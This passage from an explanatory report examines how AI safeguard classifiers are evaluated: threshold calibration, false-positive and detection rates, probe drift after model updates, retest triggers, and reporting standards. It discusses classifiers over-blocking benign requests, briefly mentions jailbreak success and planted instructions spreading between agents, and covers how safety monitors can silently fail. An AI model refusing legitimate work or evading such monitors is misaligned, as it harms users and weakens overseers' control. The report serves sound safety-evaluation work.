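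A common alternative is to set a target false-positive rate. The developer sets aside some benign cases, called a calibration set, and picks the threshold that blocks, say, 1% of them. The rate on new cases will differ, if only by chance. A threshold that blocks 16 of 1,600 calibration cases would typically block between 5 and 27 of another 1,600 similar ones, or 0.3% to 1.7%. The gap can be far larger if the new cases differ in kind.

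| Classifier | Target false-positive rate | Realised rate | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for improbable wording | 1% | 0.3% | Kumar and Sahaym |
| RAGuard | 10% | 9.8% | Kumar and Sahaym |
| DRS, another document filter | 1% | 10.3% | Kumar and Sahaym |
| TrustRAG (first stage), another document filter | None | 24.4% | Kumar and Sahaym |
| DonkeyRail, on replies by GPT-6 Luna | Below 2% | 7.8% | Xiao |
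| DonkeyRail, on replies by GPT-6.1 Sol | Below 2% | 35.9% | Xiao |
| Classifier tested for BioFirewall | 1% | 1.105% | Mahaboob Ali and colleagues |

At DonkeyRail's default threshold, most false alarms came from replies that quoted a document or reused a template because the user had asked for it. Xiao calibrated a stricter threshold by setting it just above the fourth-highest of 192 benign scores, which allowed at most three false alarms, and got none. On 192 replies to new request templates, with source documents in new formats, the same threshold gave 15 false alarms for one model and 69 for the other. It also caught far fewer attacks: of 19 replies that spread a planted instruction to two further agents, DonkeyRail flagged 11 at its default threshold and only one at Xiao's.

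BioFirewall narrowly missed its 1% false positive target because its test set contained only 362 benign protein sequences. Four false positives gave a rate of 1.105%, and three would have given 0.83%, so no threshold could have produced exactly 1%. The miss is also much smaller than the sampling error, as the 95% interval for 4 of 362 runs from about 0.4% to 2.8% even if all the sequences are independent. At this threshold the classifier detected 72% of the toxin-like sequences, with an interval of 43% to 89%. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues acknowledge that they tested this classifier separately and did not build it into the program they released. That program uses a simpler method, so the 72% is not its detection rate.

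A report should also state whether the developer chose the threshold before or after seeing the test results. Suppose the developer of the invented classifier had promised a false-positive rate below 0.5%. It finds 0.75% at 0.80, raises the threshold to 0.90 and publishes 0.19%. That figure may be about right, but the developer chose the threshold because it did well on these particular requests, and a search through hundreds of thresholds would favour lucky ones. A fresh set of requests would settle the question. Without one, the report should at least make clear that the same data served both to choose the threshold and to measure the result. (A threshold can also stop being suitable after an update, even if it was well chosen at the time.)

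### Published figures for deployed classifiers

Anthropic has published refusal rates on real traffic for its Constitutional Classifiers, which guard Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the original system, describes using harmless queries to set the thresholds. For several later designs, Cunningham and colleagues chose thresholds at which each classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This let them compare how often jailbreaks succeeded against each design at the same refusal rate.

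The final system ran in a "shadow deployment", in which classifiers judge live traffic without acting on it. Between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, it flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Many developers would not reveal this much, and the figure comes with the model, the dates and the unit of counting. The paper's main text omits the number of queries, the threshold value and the share of flagged queries that were harmful.

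The flag rate combines correct and incorrect refusals:

Flag rate = b × d + (1 − b) × f

Because the system flags 0.05% of queries, its false-positive rate can't be much above 0.05%. Its precision could still be almost anything, depending on how common harmful queries are. If the system detects 93% of harmful queries and one query in 10,000 is harmful, about 19% of its refusals are correct. If one in 2,500 is harmful, about 74% are. A reader also can't work out the detection rate from the flag rate, because a classifier that flagged 0.05% of queries at random would have the same flag rate.

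Cunningham and colleagues compare the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% with 0.38% for the original system, a fall of almost 90%. They also built their own version of the older design, with its threshold set on WildChat, and it refused 0.073% of production traffic. The new system's rate is only about a third lower than that. Much of the larger improvement may therefore come from the choice of threshold, or from differences in training and traffic, rather than from the new design.

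Sources also define the 0.38% differently. Cunningham and colleagues call it a refusal rate on production traffic, while Anthropic's blog post about their paper describes it as an increase in refusals of harmless queries. An increase excludes queries that Claude would have refused anyway, and counting only harmless queries excludes correct refusals. When Anthropic announced the original system, it said that the rise in refusals on production traffic was not statistically significant, which is compatible with a small real increase.

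Anthropic gave a much higher figure for Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026 with broad safeguards on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It said that a classifier fires, and a less capable model answers instead, in less than 5% of sessions on average. SecurityBrief quotes a security practitioner who took this to be "a roughly 5% false-positive rate", but The Hacker News (2026) points out that the figure includes requests that were rightly blocked.

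Anthropic's average is also per session, not per request. If the classifiers fired independently on 0.5% of requests, 4.9% of ten-request sessions would include at least one switch to the weaker model. The practitioner's other complaint, that legitimate security prompts triggered the safeguards far more often than 5% of the time, could well be true even if Anthropic's average is accurate. Most customers don't ask about software vulnerabilities, and their sessions bring the average down.

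In its post on redeploying Fable 5, Anthropic says it deliberately sets classifiers to fire on some requests that it knows are probably benign, and that this "safety margin" was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Elsewhere, Anthropic says that a wider margin means more false positives but more confidence that the classifiers will catch harmful behaviour. Readers can tell from these statements which way the threshold moved, but to judge what was given up for the extra protection, they need the false positive and false negative rates before and after the move.

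In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that an update reduced biology-related switches by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules on what counts as harmful and retrained it, so this was more than a change of threshold. A retrained classifier has a new ROC curve, and it may wrongly block fewer requests without missing more harmful ones. Anthropic reports that the new version still "generally" fires on harmful and dual-use research requests. Detection rates for both versions on the same requests would show whether the update reduced safety.

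### Decision thresholds in capability tests

In tests of dangerous capabilities, the threshold is instead a decision threshold, the test result that a developer treats as showing that a capability is present or absent. McCaslin and colleagues, in their STREAM standard, ask developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern. They also ask what evidence would prove the developer's overall conclusion wrong and whether the developer registered those conditions in advance.

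Ruling a capability in and ruling it out usually require different thresholds. For example, a developer might decide that a score below 40% on a virology test rules out expert-level help and that a score above 70% rules it in. A score of 55% would then be inconclusive, and the developer would need to do more testing. The rule should also allow for sampling error, since a score of 33% on only 33 questions would not rule the capability out with much confidence.

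A safeguard classifier applies its threshold to thousands of requests, and testers can count its mistakes, but a developer uses a decision threshold once per model and may never learn whether the verdict was right. The developer therefore has no error rate to publish, which makes it more important to set the threshold in advance. A company with a finished model and a launch date has strong reasons to read an awkward score generously, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it has done so unless they know what it would have concluded from other scores.

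Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports a test of how well a version without safeguards could run an online influence campaign. The score fell within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, saying that the test appeared to be saturated (scores were too close to the maximum to be informative) and that the model was trying to influence simulated people instead of real ones.

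Both reasons are sensible. But the simulated people were part of the test's design, and a reader would want to know whether Anthropic had decided before the run that a high score could not show that the model had the capability. If it had, the test could still have helped rule the capability out, since a model that fails to influence simulated people is probably less worrying.

Some decision thresholds are described in words, without a score. A model reaches Anthropic's CB-1 threshold if it can give meaningful help to someone with a basic technical background in making a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In the system card for the earlier Mythos 5, Anthropic had called its judgement "much less clear" than for previous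 models. No single test decides whether a model has reached a threshold like these, so a developer can't set a single score for it in advance. The developer can still write down which result on each test would count towards the threshold, and how heavily.

Fixing a threshold in advance is a problem if the test turns out to be faulty, as FrontierMath did. A developer that found similar errors in a bioweapons test would be foolish to keep its original threshold, but it could publish that threshold, the verdict under it and its reason for departing from it.

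## Changes that require the evaluation to be repeated

The hypothetical classifier blocked 372 of 400 harmful requests and 12 of 1,600 benign ones. Changing any one of the test population, system version, configuration, grader or threshold can change those counts.

Some changes don't require repeating the whole test. If the testers kept the classifier's score for each request, they can calculate the result at a new threshold by recounting. They can also pass a language model's saved answers to a new grader without running the model again. The table suggests how a developer could sort changes in advance.

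| Element | Full rerun | Partial rerun | Note in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test population | The developer finds that the system trained on the test cases | Customers start writing in a new language: test that language | Corrected spelling in the description of the test set |
| Version | New model or retrained classifier | New main model behind a classifier that reads only requests: retest the model's own refusals | New name for identical files |
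| Configuration | New tools, internet access, harness or reasoning setting | Reworded system prompt: retest harmful and difficult benign requests | Same weights on another type of chip |
| Grader | New grader, and nobody kept the answers | New grader: regrade the stored answers | Faster copy of the grader that gives identical verdicts |
| Threshold | New threshold, and nobody kept the scores | New threshold: recount the stored scores, and add fresh cases if those scores served to choose it | New staff review flagged requests at the same threshold |

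If a partial rerun produces unexpected results, the developer should repeat the full evaluation. For example, if rewording the system prompt changes the verdict on several difficult requests, the developer has little reason to trust the old results on ordinary requests.

The test population can also go out of date when the system itself hasn't changed. In *ARC-2*, a draft proposal for certifying robots, Eide and Holt (2026) would restrict what a robot may do if it gets worse, but certify it again if the warehouse around it changes, because the old certificate no longer describes the place where it works. They also require any confirmed failure that led to a new certification to become part of the next test, which is a sensible rule for safeguards too.

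### A frozen threshold under 16 model updates

A safeguard can stop working after a model update even if nobody has altered the safeguard. Shire and Kim (2026) tested whether this happens with probes in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, a November preprint. A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes a prompt, rather than the prompt's text. An update changes those numbers, so the probe receives different input even when the prompt is the same.

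The experiment had three steps:

1. Shire and Kim trained a probe on the old model and set its threshold to flag about 1% of benign prompts.
2. They replaced the old model with its successor and kept everything else about the probe: its weights, the layer of the model it reads, the scaling of its inputs and the threshold.
3. They ran the same harmful and benign prompts through both models and compared the shares that the probe flagged.

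The probe counted as damaged if its false-positive rate at least doubled or fell to half or less. In the first case it "fails closed" and blocks too much, and in the second it "fails open" and becomes more permissive than the developer intended.

All 16 updates involved small public models from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Phi families. Shire and Kim tested two of the updates again on a second set of prompts, which makes 18 comparisons.

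| Kind of update | Comparisons | False-positive rate at least doubled | Fell to half or less | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly from a base model to an assistant | 9 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Later releases and single steps of training | 9 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

The probe was damaged in 11 of 18 comparisons. In ten of them, the false-positive rate at least doubled and the detection rate also rose, so the harm was to people with benign prompts. The largest rise in the false-positive rate, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when Mistral 7B went from base model to assistant. The other case was more dangerous because the probe's detection rate fell from 73.8% to 36.5% when a later Mistral assistant went from version 0.1 to 0.2.

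The area under the ROC curve (AUC) did not reflect these changes, falling only from 0.917 to 0.911 in the comparison with the largest rise and from 0.978 to 0.973 in the one where detection halved. Shire and Kim also applied an existing rule that classifies a probe as stale if its AUC drops by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70, and none of the 18 qualified. Harmful prompts still scored higher than benign ones, but the scores had moved relative to the threshold. Using only the shift in the average benign score and the increase in the scores' spread, Shire and Kim could account for the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in about 90% of 63 comparisons.

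Resetting the threshold brought the false-positive rate back to its target. Shire and Kim scored 1,000 stored benign prompts with the new model and picked the threshold that flagged 1% of them. On other benign prompts, the rate was then between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine comparisons of the first group. This method needs no new labels because the developer already knows that the stored prompts are benign.

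Resetting the threshold did not always restore detection. For the Mistral update with the largest rise, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after the reset. On the second set of prompts, detection fell from 71.3% to 62.6%. In the other seven comparisons, detection stayed close to its old level or improved. A developer who resets a threshold still has to rerun the harmful cases before publishing a detection rate.

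Other results bear on what a partial rerun should contain. After an update to Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, the false-positive rate on the main benign prompts was 1.17 times its old value, but the probe flagged harmless prompts that sound dangerous 2.18 times as often. A rerun on ordinary traffic alone would have missed the larger increase. Running one Mistral model on a different type of chip slightly altered the activations at 16 of the 17 layers examined, but changed the false-positive rate by less than 0.3%. This is decent evidence that a change of chip can be noted in the record without repeating the evaluation, though it comes from a single model.

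The count of 11 in 18 is tentative. Shire and Kim chose the cut-offs of double and half after seeing their first scores, and in four of the ten comparisons above the upper cut-off, the range across repeated splits of the data extends below it. Only six of the 18 comparisons count as damaged when thresholds are set to flag 5% of benign prompts instead of 1%. The two groups of updates also differ in how the models received their prompts, so the table does not prove that turning a base model into an assistant is the riskier kind of update.

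Shire and Kim also do not claim that any company replaces a model while leaving its probe unchanged. Changing the main model would not cause this problem for a classifier that reads only the text of requests, like the invented one, but rebuilding the classifier itself on a newer model could.

### A rerun of the invented test

Suppose the developer does exactly that, keeps the threshold at 0.80 and runs the same 2,000 requests again.

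| | Old build | New build |
|---|---|---|
| Benign requests blocked | 12 of 1,600 (0.75%) | 27 of 1,600 (1.69%) |
| Harmful requests blocked | 372 of 400 (93%) | 380 of 400 (95%) |
| Accuracy | 98% | 97.65% |

Wrongful blocks have increased by a factor of 2.25 (27 ÷ 12), which counts as damage under Shire and Kim's rule. Accuracy has barely changed, and a developer who looked only at the detection rate would report an improvement.

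The effect on customers depends on whether the 15 extra wrongful blocks fall on difficult or ordinary benign requests. In the original test, 10 of the 12 wrongful blocks were among the 400 difficult requests and 2 were among the 1,200 from ordinary traffic. If all 15 extra blocks fall on difficult requests, the wrongful-block rate for ordinary traffic stays at 0.17%. If all 15 fall on ordinary requests, that rate rises to 17 ÷ 1,200 = 1.42%, and a company with a million ordinary requests should expect about 14,000 wrongful blocks instead of 1,700. The overall ratio is 2.25 in both cases.

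A ratio based on 12 blocks is also unstable. If the developer drew 1,600 fresh benign requests for each build and the true rate stayed at 0.75%, the measured rate would double or halve by chance from one build to the next about one time in eight. A true doubling, to 1.5%, would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only about half the time.

Detecting a change reliably takes more cases. A common standard is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding a change that is really there, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. For a rise from p₁ to p₂ with separate cases for each version, the number of cases per version is roughly:

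n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a rise from 1% to 2%:

n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) ÷ 0.01² = about 2,300

The developer would need about 2,300 benign cases for the old version and another 2,300 for the new one, and more if the cases resemble one another.

Running the same cases on both versions can require far fewer cases than testing each version on a separate sample. A request that both versions block, or both let through, gives no evidence of a difference between them, so only the changed verdicts matter. If the versions were equally strict, a changed verdict would be equally likely to go in either direction. McNemar's test compares the changed verdicts with that even split.

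In the invented rerun, suppose the new build still blocks the original 12 requests and blocks 15 more. All 15 changes go in the same direction, which would happen by chance 0.006% of the time (2 × 0.5¹⁵). But the new build could reach the same total by releasing the original 12 and blocking 27 others. The evidence would then be much weaker, because a split at least as uneven as 27 to 12 would occur by chance about 2.4% of the time. The report should therefore give the number of changed verdicts in each direction as well as the two totals.

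The saving depends on how far the two versions agree. To detect a rise from 1% to 2% with the same power, a developer needs:

- about 790 shared cases if the new version still blocks everything the old one blocked
- about 1,200 if it releases a quarter of those cases
- about 2,300 if the two versions' wrongful blocks have nothing to do with each other

Statistical significance requires at least six changes, all in the same direction, since 2 × 0.5⁶ is 3.1%. With 790 cases, the developer should expect about eight new blocks and has an 80% chance of getting at least six.

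With a language model, some verdicts change between runs even without an update, so the developer needs several runs per prompt, or more prompts. A developer who reuses the same cases to compare versions at every release will also learn which changes do well on them, so the test set needs some new requests from time to time.

### Capability, drift and component triggers

A developer that knows its system has changed has to decide how much to retest. Abraham and Bucknall, in their study of silent updates, propose rules for when a change should also create a duty to outsiders. They object to terms such as "material change" and "substantial modification", which existing governance frameworks use without tying them to clear behavioural thresholds, and would replace these terms with three triggers.

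| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a dangerous capability that was absent before | Evaluate the system again in full |
| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move further than a calibrated limit | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to a system prompt, classifier, retrieval system, router, tool, tokenizer or computing budget | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

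Abraham and Bucknall describe their numerical thresholds as illustrative. They leave open which behaviours matter most and how much drift is too much.

Disclosure alone seems too weak a response when the changed component is a safeguard. Raising the invented classifier's threshold to 0.90, for example, would be a component change. It would also shift refusals on a fixed safety test, but that would set off the capability trigger only if somebody ran the test. It would be better to require a short test of harmful and difficult benign requests after every change to a safeguard, to show whether a full evaluation is necessary.

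Abraham and Bucknall expect companies to resist precise triggers because they make compliance more expensive, expose companies to more audits and take away some of their current freedom to update systems silently. They reply that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already operate under formal rules for disclosing changes and re-evaluating products. They do not claim that AI carries the same risks as those industries, so the comparison shows that such rules are workable but does not show that the benefits of these particular rules justify the burden on companies.

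Matching the response to the trigger also keeps the cost down. Eide and Holt argue that most alarms for rare kinds of robot failure will be false however the designers combine the warning signs, so these alarms should set off an inexpensive response. Similarly, a drift trigger that led straight to months of expert testing would soon become unaffordable, whereas one that led to a corrected document might not.

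Frequent small updates can each stay under the limit while their combined effect exceeds it. If a classifier's false-positive rate rises by 10% with every update, no single update comes close to doubling it, but after eight updates the rate is 1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14 times the original. Comparing each version with the last fully evaluated version, instead of with its immediate predecessor, would catch this.

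Shire and Kim's results suggest that small updates should not be exempt either. In one set of experiments, they gave a Mistral model only 25 steps of extra training on a safety dataset, and the false-positive rate at the worst-affected layer rose to 21 times its target. The same number of steps on general instructions raised it to 1.6 times the target. After 100 steps on the safety data, the worst layer's rate was about 10 times the target, so the amount of training was a poor predictor of how much the false-positive rate would rise.

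Checking every update need not take much work. Software can count how many stored benign prompts score above the threshold before and after each update, and people need to get involved only when the count changes. Shire and Kim tested this count on 156 combinations of update and model layer. It flagged about 94% of the damaged cases and cleared about 89% of the undamaged ones, while the rule based on AUC flagged about 2% of the damaged ones.

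The third objection is that companies will tune their systems to the trigger test. If a fixed set of prompts decides whether a full evaluation is due, a company can keep its system's answers to those prompts stable while the rest of the system's behavior changes. Abraham and Bucknall accept this objection. They suggest changing the benchmarks regularly or giving qualified outsiders access to prompts that the company has not seen, but concede that neither would remove the problem.

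### Triggers in developers' safety frameworks

Some developers' published frameworks for dangerous capabilities already include rules for what triggers a new assessment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4, effective 8 July) uses both a schedule and judgements about capability. Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports cover the dangers of all its deployed models together and are separate from the system card for each release.

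| What happens | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Three to six months pass | A new Risk Report |
| It releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has analysed publicly | A separate analysis of that model's risks |
| It determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research | A separate analysis within 30 days |
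| It departs from the safeguards that a Risk Report described | A record of "noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in a later Risk Report |

The last row resembles Abraham and Bucknall's component trigger, but it allows more time and more discretion. If Anthropic loosened a classifier just after one report, the public might not read about it until the next, up to six months later. Under the policy, Anthropic should still make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. A change that only blocked more benign requests, like the one in the invented rerun, would probably not count as noteworthy in a policy about catastrophic risks.

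An earlier version of the policy required Anthropic to carry out a comprehensive assessment if six months had passed since the last one or if "effective compute" had grown more than fourfold, according to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods. The discussion includes a complaint that Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether either condition applied. Even so, an auditor with access to the records could verify a fourfold increase, while two honest people could disagree about whether a model is "significantly more capable".

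A strict timetable can also force testers to rush. Anthropic (2026) records on its policy's update page that it once finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month limit. It used the extra days to get better performance out of the model, then lengthened the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush. A rushed test can be worse than a late one, because testers who fail to draw out a model's full ability will report that it is safer than it is.

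OpenAI's published wording ties evaluation more to a model's stage and to new evidence. *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with evaluations of the model and its safeguards at each stage and a safety review before the next. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lets an internal Safety Advisory Group recommend further evaluation or stronger protections, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that, under the same framework, OpenAI can also reopen an assessment if new data surfaces.

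Tying reviews to stages rather than a calendar means that a model cannot be released between scheduled assessments without passing a review. Stages help less after release, when changes come as small updates. New data is a broad enough trigger to cover those updates, but reopening an assessment is optional, and somebody has to collect the data first. OpenAI's rules may also change soon, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

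Anthropic revised its policy four times between February and July 2026, and one revision changed the rule for analysing individual models between Risk Reports. A model report that relies on such a policy should therefore name the version in force, just as it names the version of a benchmark.

### Changes approved in advance for medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows a manufacturer to make changes to medical software without a new application if they are covered by a predetermined change control plan that the FDA has authorised. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application for the device. In it, the manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will test each one and assesses the risks. A significant change outside the plan still requires a new application.

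Eide and Holt refer to these plans when they discuss systems whose parts change constantly, for example because they keep learning or look up documents. A hash of such a system would be different every week, so a regulator comparing hashes would learn only that something had changed. Eide and Holt propose instead measuring whether the system has stayed within a range of changes approved in advance.

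For the invented classifier, a plan of this kind could be short:

- Permitted change: monthly retraining on newly discovered attacks, for typed requests in English
- Test: the stored 2,000 requests on both builds, plus 400 fresh harmful requests
- Condition for release: at most 16 of the 1,600 benign requests blocked, and at least 372 of the 400 stored harmful ones
- Outside the plan: a new language, images, or a classifier built on a different model

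This plan would not cover the rebuilt classifier in the rerun, because the developer moved it to a newer model. Even if the plan had allowed that change, the 27 wrongful blocks would have stopped the release. The developer could raise the threshold until the classifier blocked no more than 16 benign requests, but would then have to confirm that it still caught 372 harmful ones.

The FDA's approach differs from the developers' frameworks mainly in that the FDA can refuse a manufacturer's plan, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI write their own triggers and decide for themselves when a change has met one. A developer could still adopt the method voluntarily by publishing its permitted changes and release conditions before an update, so that outsiders could check the update against them.

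Medical software also has a stated purpose, such as finding a particular disease in a particular kind of scan, so it is fairly easy to tell whether a change goes beyond the plan. People use a general chatbot for almost anything, and its developer could not list every ability an update might add. Change control plans would probably work better for safeguard classifiers, which perform one task and have two error rates, than for the models they protect.

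## What existing reporting standards and laws require

Several groups have published voluntary standards for reporting AI evaluations. The European Union and California impose legal duties on the developers of the largest models. Most of these standards and laws deal with dangerous capabilities, so they apply less well to tests of safeguards such as the invented classifier.

### STREAM

McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a reporting standard for benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities, in August 2025. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: the threat the test relates to (3), how the testers built and graded it (9), how they drew out the model's abilities (3), the results (3), comparisons with people (5) and the developer's conclusions (5). Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so only 19 to 23 apply to most individual evaluations.

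STREAM grew out of an earlier checklist by Luca Righetti, one of its authors. The three lead authors each drafted an expansion of it, then they merged the drafts and revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people then used a near-final version to score two recent model reports, and the authors clarified the wording in response. To discourage vague answers, they preferred to ask about specifics, such as the question-writers' experience and whether anyone had independently reviewed the answer key, rather than how the developer built the test.

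A report earns one point for each criterion it meets in full, half a point if it meets only a stated minimum, and nothing otherwise. The table shows the criteria closest to the five disclosures.

| Subject | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | How many distinct questions or tasks the model faced | For a shortened test, also the original number and how the testers chose the subset |
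| Model version | Which versions the testers used, and whether any is identical to the released one | If none is, also an estimate of the difference in capability |
| Safeguards | Which ones were active, and whether the testers tried to bypass them | Also how hard they tried, or why they did not |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar measure | Also the number of runs |
| Decision threshold | Whether a score could be strong evidence that the capability is present or absent | Also the score ranges, the reasons for them, and whether the testers set them before or after the run |

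A report that met only the minimum for every criterion would get half marks, as would one that fully met half the criteria and ignored the rest, which might include the model version. Readers therefore need the score for each criterion as well as the total.

STREAM gives strong guidance on decision thresholds. In one of its example answers, an imaginary developer registers in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level skill at laboratory troubleshooting, because people with only an undergraduate science degree score 60%. A higher score would be weak evidence for the skill and would require more tests. The developer also acknowledges that about 30% of the questions concern techniques that most misuse would not need.

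A report can still get full credit on this criterion without giving any score ranges if it states that the evaluation contributed little to the safety assessment. This is sensible for minor tests, but a developer could decide that a test was minor after seeing an unfavorable score. A reader could rule this out only if the developer had decided in advance how important each test was.

McCaslin and colleagues also want reports to include how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreements about them. Another criterion is a prediction of how much better prompting and tools might improve the model over the next three to six months. In the example answer, the developer expects users to get about 1.3 times the performance on most chemical and biological tasks within four months. Such a prediction gives readers a rough idea of when the results will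 go out of date, but STREAM has no criterion on which changes would require a new test.

The model report itself must contain all this information. For example, a report gets no credit for human expert scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper. The rule makes reports longer, but readers don't have to rely on outside pages that may change, as FrontierMath's did.

McCaslin and colleagues call STREAM "version 1" and think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. They warn that it is not sufficient for red-teaming (where people attack a system to find its weaknesses) or human uplift studies. Extending it to safeguard classifiers would be harder, because a capability benchmark has no benign class. If the developer of the invented classifier applied STREAM anyway, "2,000 requests" would earn full credit for the number of cases, and "98%, with a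 95% interval of 97.3% to 98.5%" would meet the minimum for uncertainty. The report could include both entries without disclosing that 28 of the 40 errors were missed harmful requests.

### Audit Cards, Evaluation Cards and VERSIO-AI

In 2025, Staufer and colleagues proposed Audit Cards, a checklist drawing on 25 earlier papers and interviews with 10 experts. It covers more kinds of evaluation than STREAM, including red-teaming and studies with users. The checklist deals mainly with who the testers were, who paid them, what access and time they had, and who reviewed the work. It also includes the specific version of the system, the parts left out of the test, and any tools the model could use.

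It is the only one of these checklists with a section on when a result expires. Testers should state how long they expect the evaluation to remain relevant, when any follow-up will take place and what would make the result obsolete, including changes to the tested system, discoveries about similar systems and general technological advances. This is useful because a new jailbreak published for one company's model can undermine a safety result for another's, even if neither company has changed anything.

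Staufer and colleagues refer testers to other guides for the test cases themselves. A complete audit card for the invented classifier could therefore list its build, its testers and the triggers for repeating the evaluation without stating that the test included 400 harmful requests. AEF-1, a standard from a group of outside evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum, also concentrates on the circumstances of an evaluation. It sets minimum conditions for evaluators' access, independence and transparency.

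For Evaluation Cards, Reuel and colleagues reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice, extracted 730 recommendations and sorted them into five stages: design, preparation, execution, later maintenance and publication. They built software that fills in as much of the record as it can from existing databases, because they think developers rarely complete forms by hand. The software mostly cannot capture decisions that do not appear in published documents, such as those about pilot runs.

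The software gives each score a path with up to five levels: a family of benchmarks, a composite that combines several of them, the single benchmark, a subset of it (a "split") and the scoring rule. For example, it records a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 "on MATH" as an accuracy score on the advanced questions of MATH-500, published by the company Artificial Analysis. The software also flags missing settings, incomplete documentation, results that come only from the model's developer, and scores that cannot be compared because the tests differed.

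This structure would suit a safeguard test well. If the invented test's harmful and benign requests were separate splits, each would have its own rate, and nobody could publish the pooled 98% without showing what it combined. But Reuel and colleagues describe their standard as permissive, so a card with most fields blank is still valid. The software can show that information is missing but can't make the developer supply it.

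VERSIO-AI is a checklist for academic papers that test language models on practical tasks, such as diagnosis or legal research. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) proposed it in *Frontier Lag* after auditing such papers. Only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full gave the date of the test. Of those that tested models with an optional reasoning mode, 21.2% disclosed whether it was on. Abstracts often drew conclusions about "AI" in general from a test of one older or cheaper model.

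Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate why settings matter with a simple calculation. Suppose that nine settings, such as the reasoning mode, the tools and the prompt, each leave a model with 90% of the ability it would show at the best setting. If their effects are independent, the model shows

0.9⁹ = 39%

of its full ability. They acknowledge that real settings interact and can compensate for one another, so the figure is only an illustration.

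Version 1.2 of the checklist has 13 items, and the authors propose that journals should reject a paper that fails any of three core ones:

- the exact model identifier that the provider uses
- the kind of capability the paper claims to measure, which must fit the model tested (a paper on a small, cheap model cannot present its result as the limit of current AI)
- whether reasoning was on or off, if the model has such a mode

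Reporting the three items would take about two sentences. A separate specification of the same checklist has a different rule, under which journals would reject papers that omit the model identifier or the evaluation date. This inconsistency is acknowledged but unresolved. For safety reports, the date seems the better choice, since a developer can update the classifiers around a model without changing its identifier. None of the 13 items is specifically about safeguards, so tests with the filters on and off could look the same on the checklist.

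Gringras and Salahshoor would like medical reporting guidelines, including STARD-AI, to include their VERSIO-AI items. This combination could also work well for safeguards, because STARD already covers thresholds and both false positives and false negatives, and VERSIO-AI would add the exact model and its settings.

### Guidance from government institutes

In January 2026 NIST published a draft of AI 800-2, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers how to choose and run benchmarks for language models and AI agents, and how to analyse and report the results. It is voluntary and is meant mainly for the technical staff who run evaluations. It concentrates on what models can do, although many of its practices would also suit tests of other behaviour. A set of international guidelines from July still linked to the draft,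 which suggests that NIST had not finished it by then.

Those guidelines are the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* for automated evaluations, written for outside evaluators who use existing tests. They are more practical than STREAM but cover less than their title suggests, since they exclude safeguard and refusal tests, agent tests, studies of a model's tendencies, human uplift studies and the interpretation of results. They address the balance between missed cases and false alarms only indirectly, through an example about hiring software in which one company may care most about finding every strong candidate and another about filtering out weak ones.

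Within that scope, the network asks evaluators to record the model version, the company hosting it, the reasoning and sampling settings, whether safeguards were on, and an identifier for the exact test code. It also recommends giving each test a three-part version number, such as 1.0.0. The first number changes when the design changes significantly, the second when someone adds or adjusts something, and the third when someone fixes a bug. A developer could use these numbers to decide when to repeat a test, by treating scores as not comparable when the first number differs.

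Evaluators often try several prompts and settings to get the best performance from a model. If they do this on the same questions they use for the final score, the score will be too high. The network therefore suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and reserving 20–30% for the final score, which makes the denominator much smaller. A developer with 33 expert questions would have between seven and ten left for the final score. Even a perfect score on ten questions has a 95% interval that starts at about 72%.

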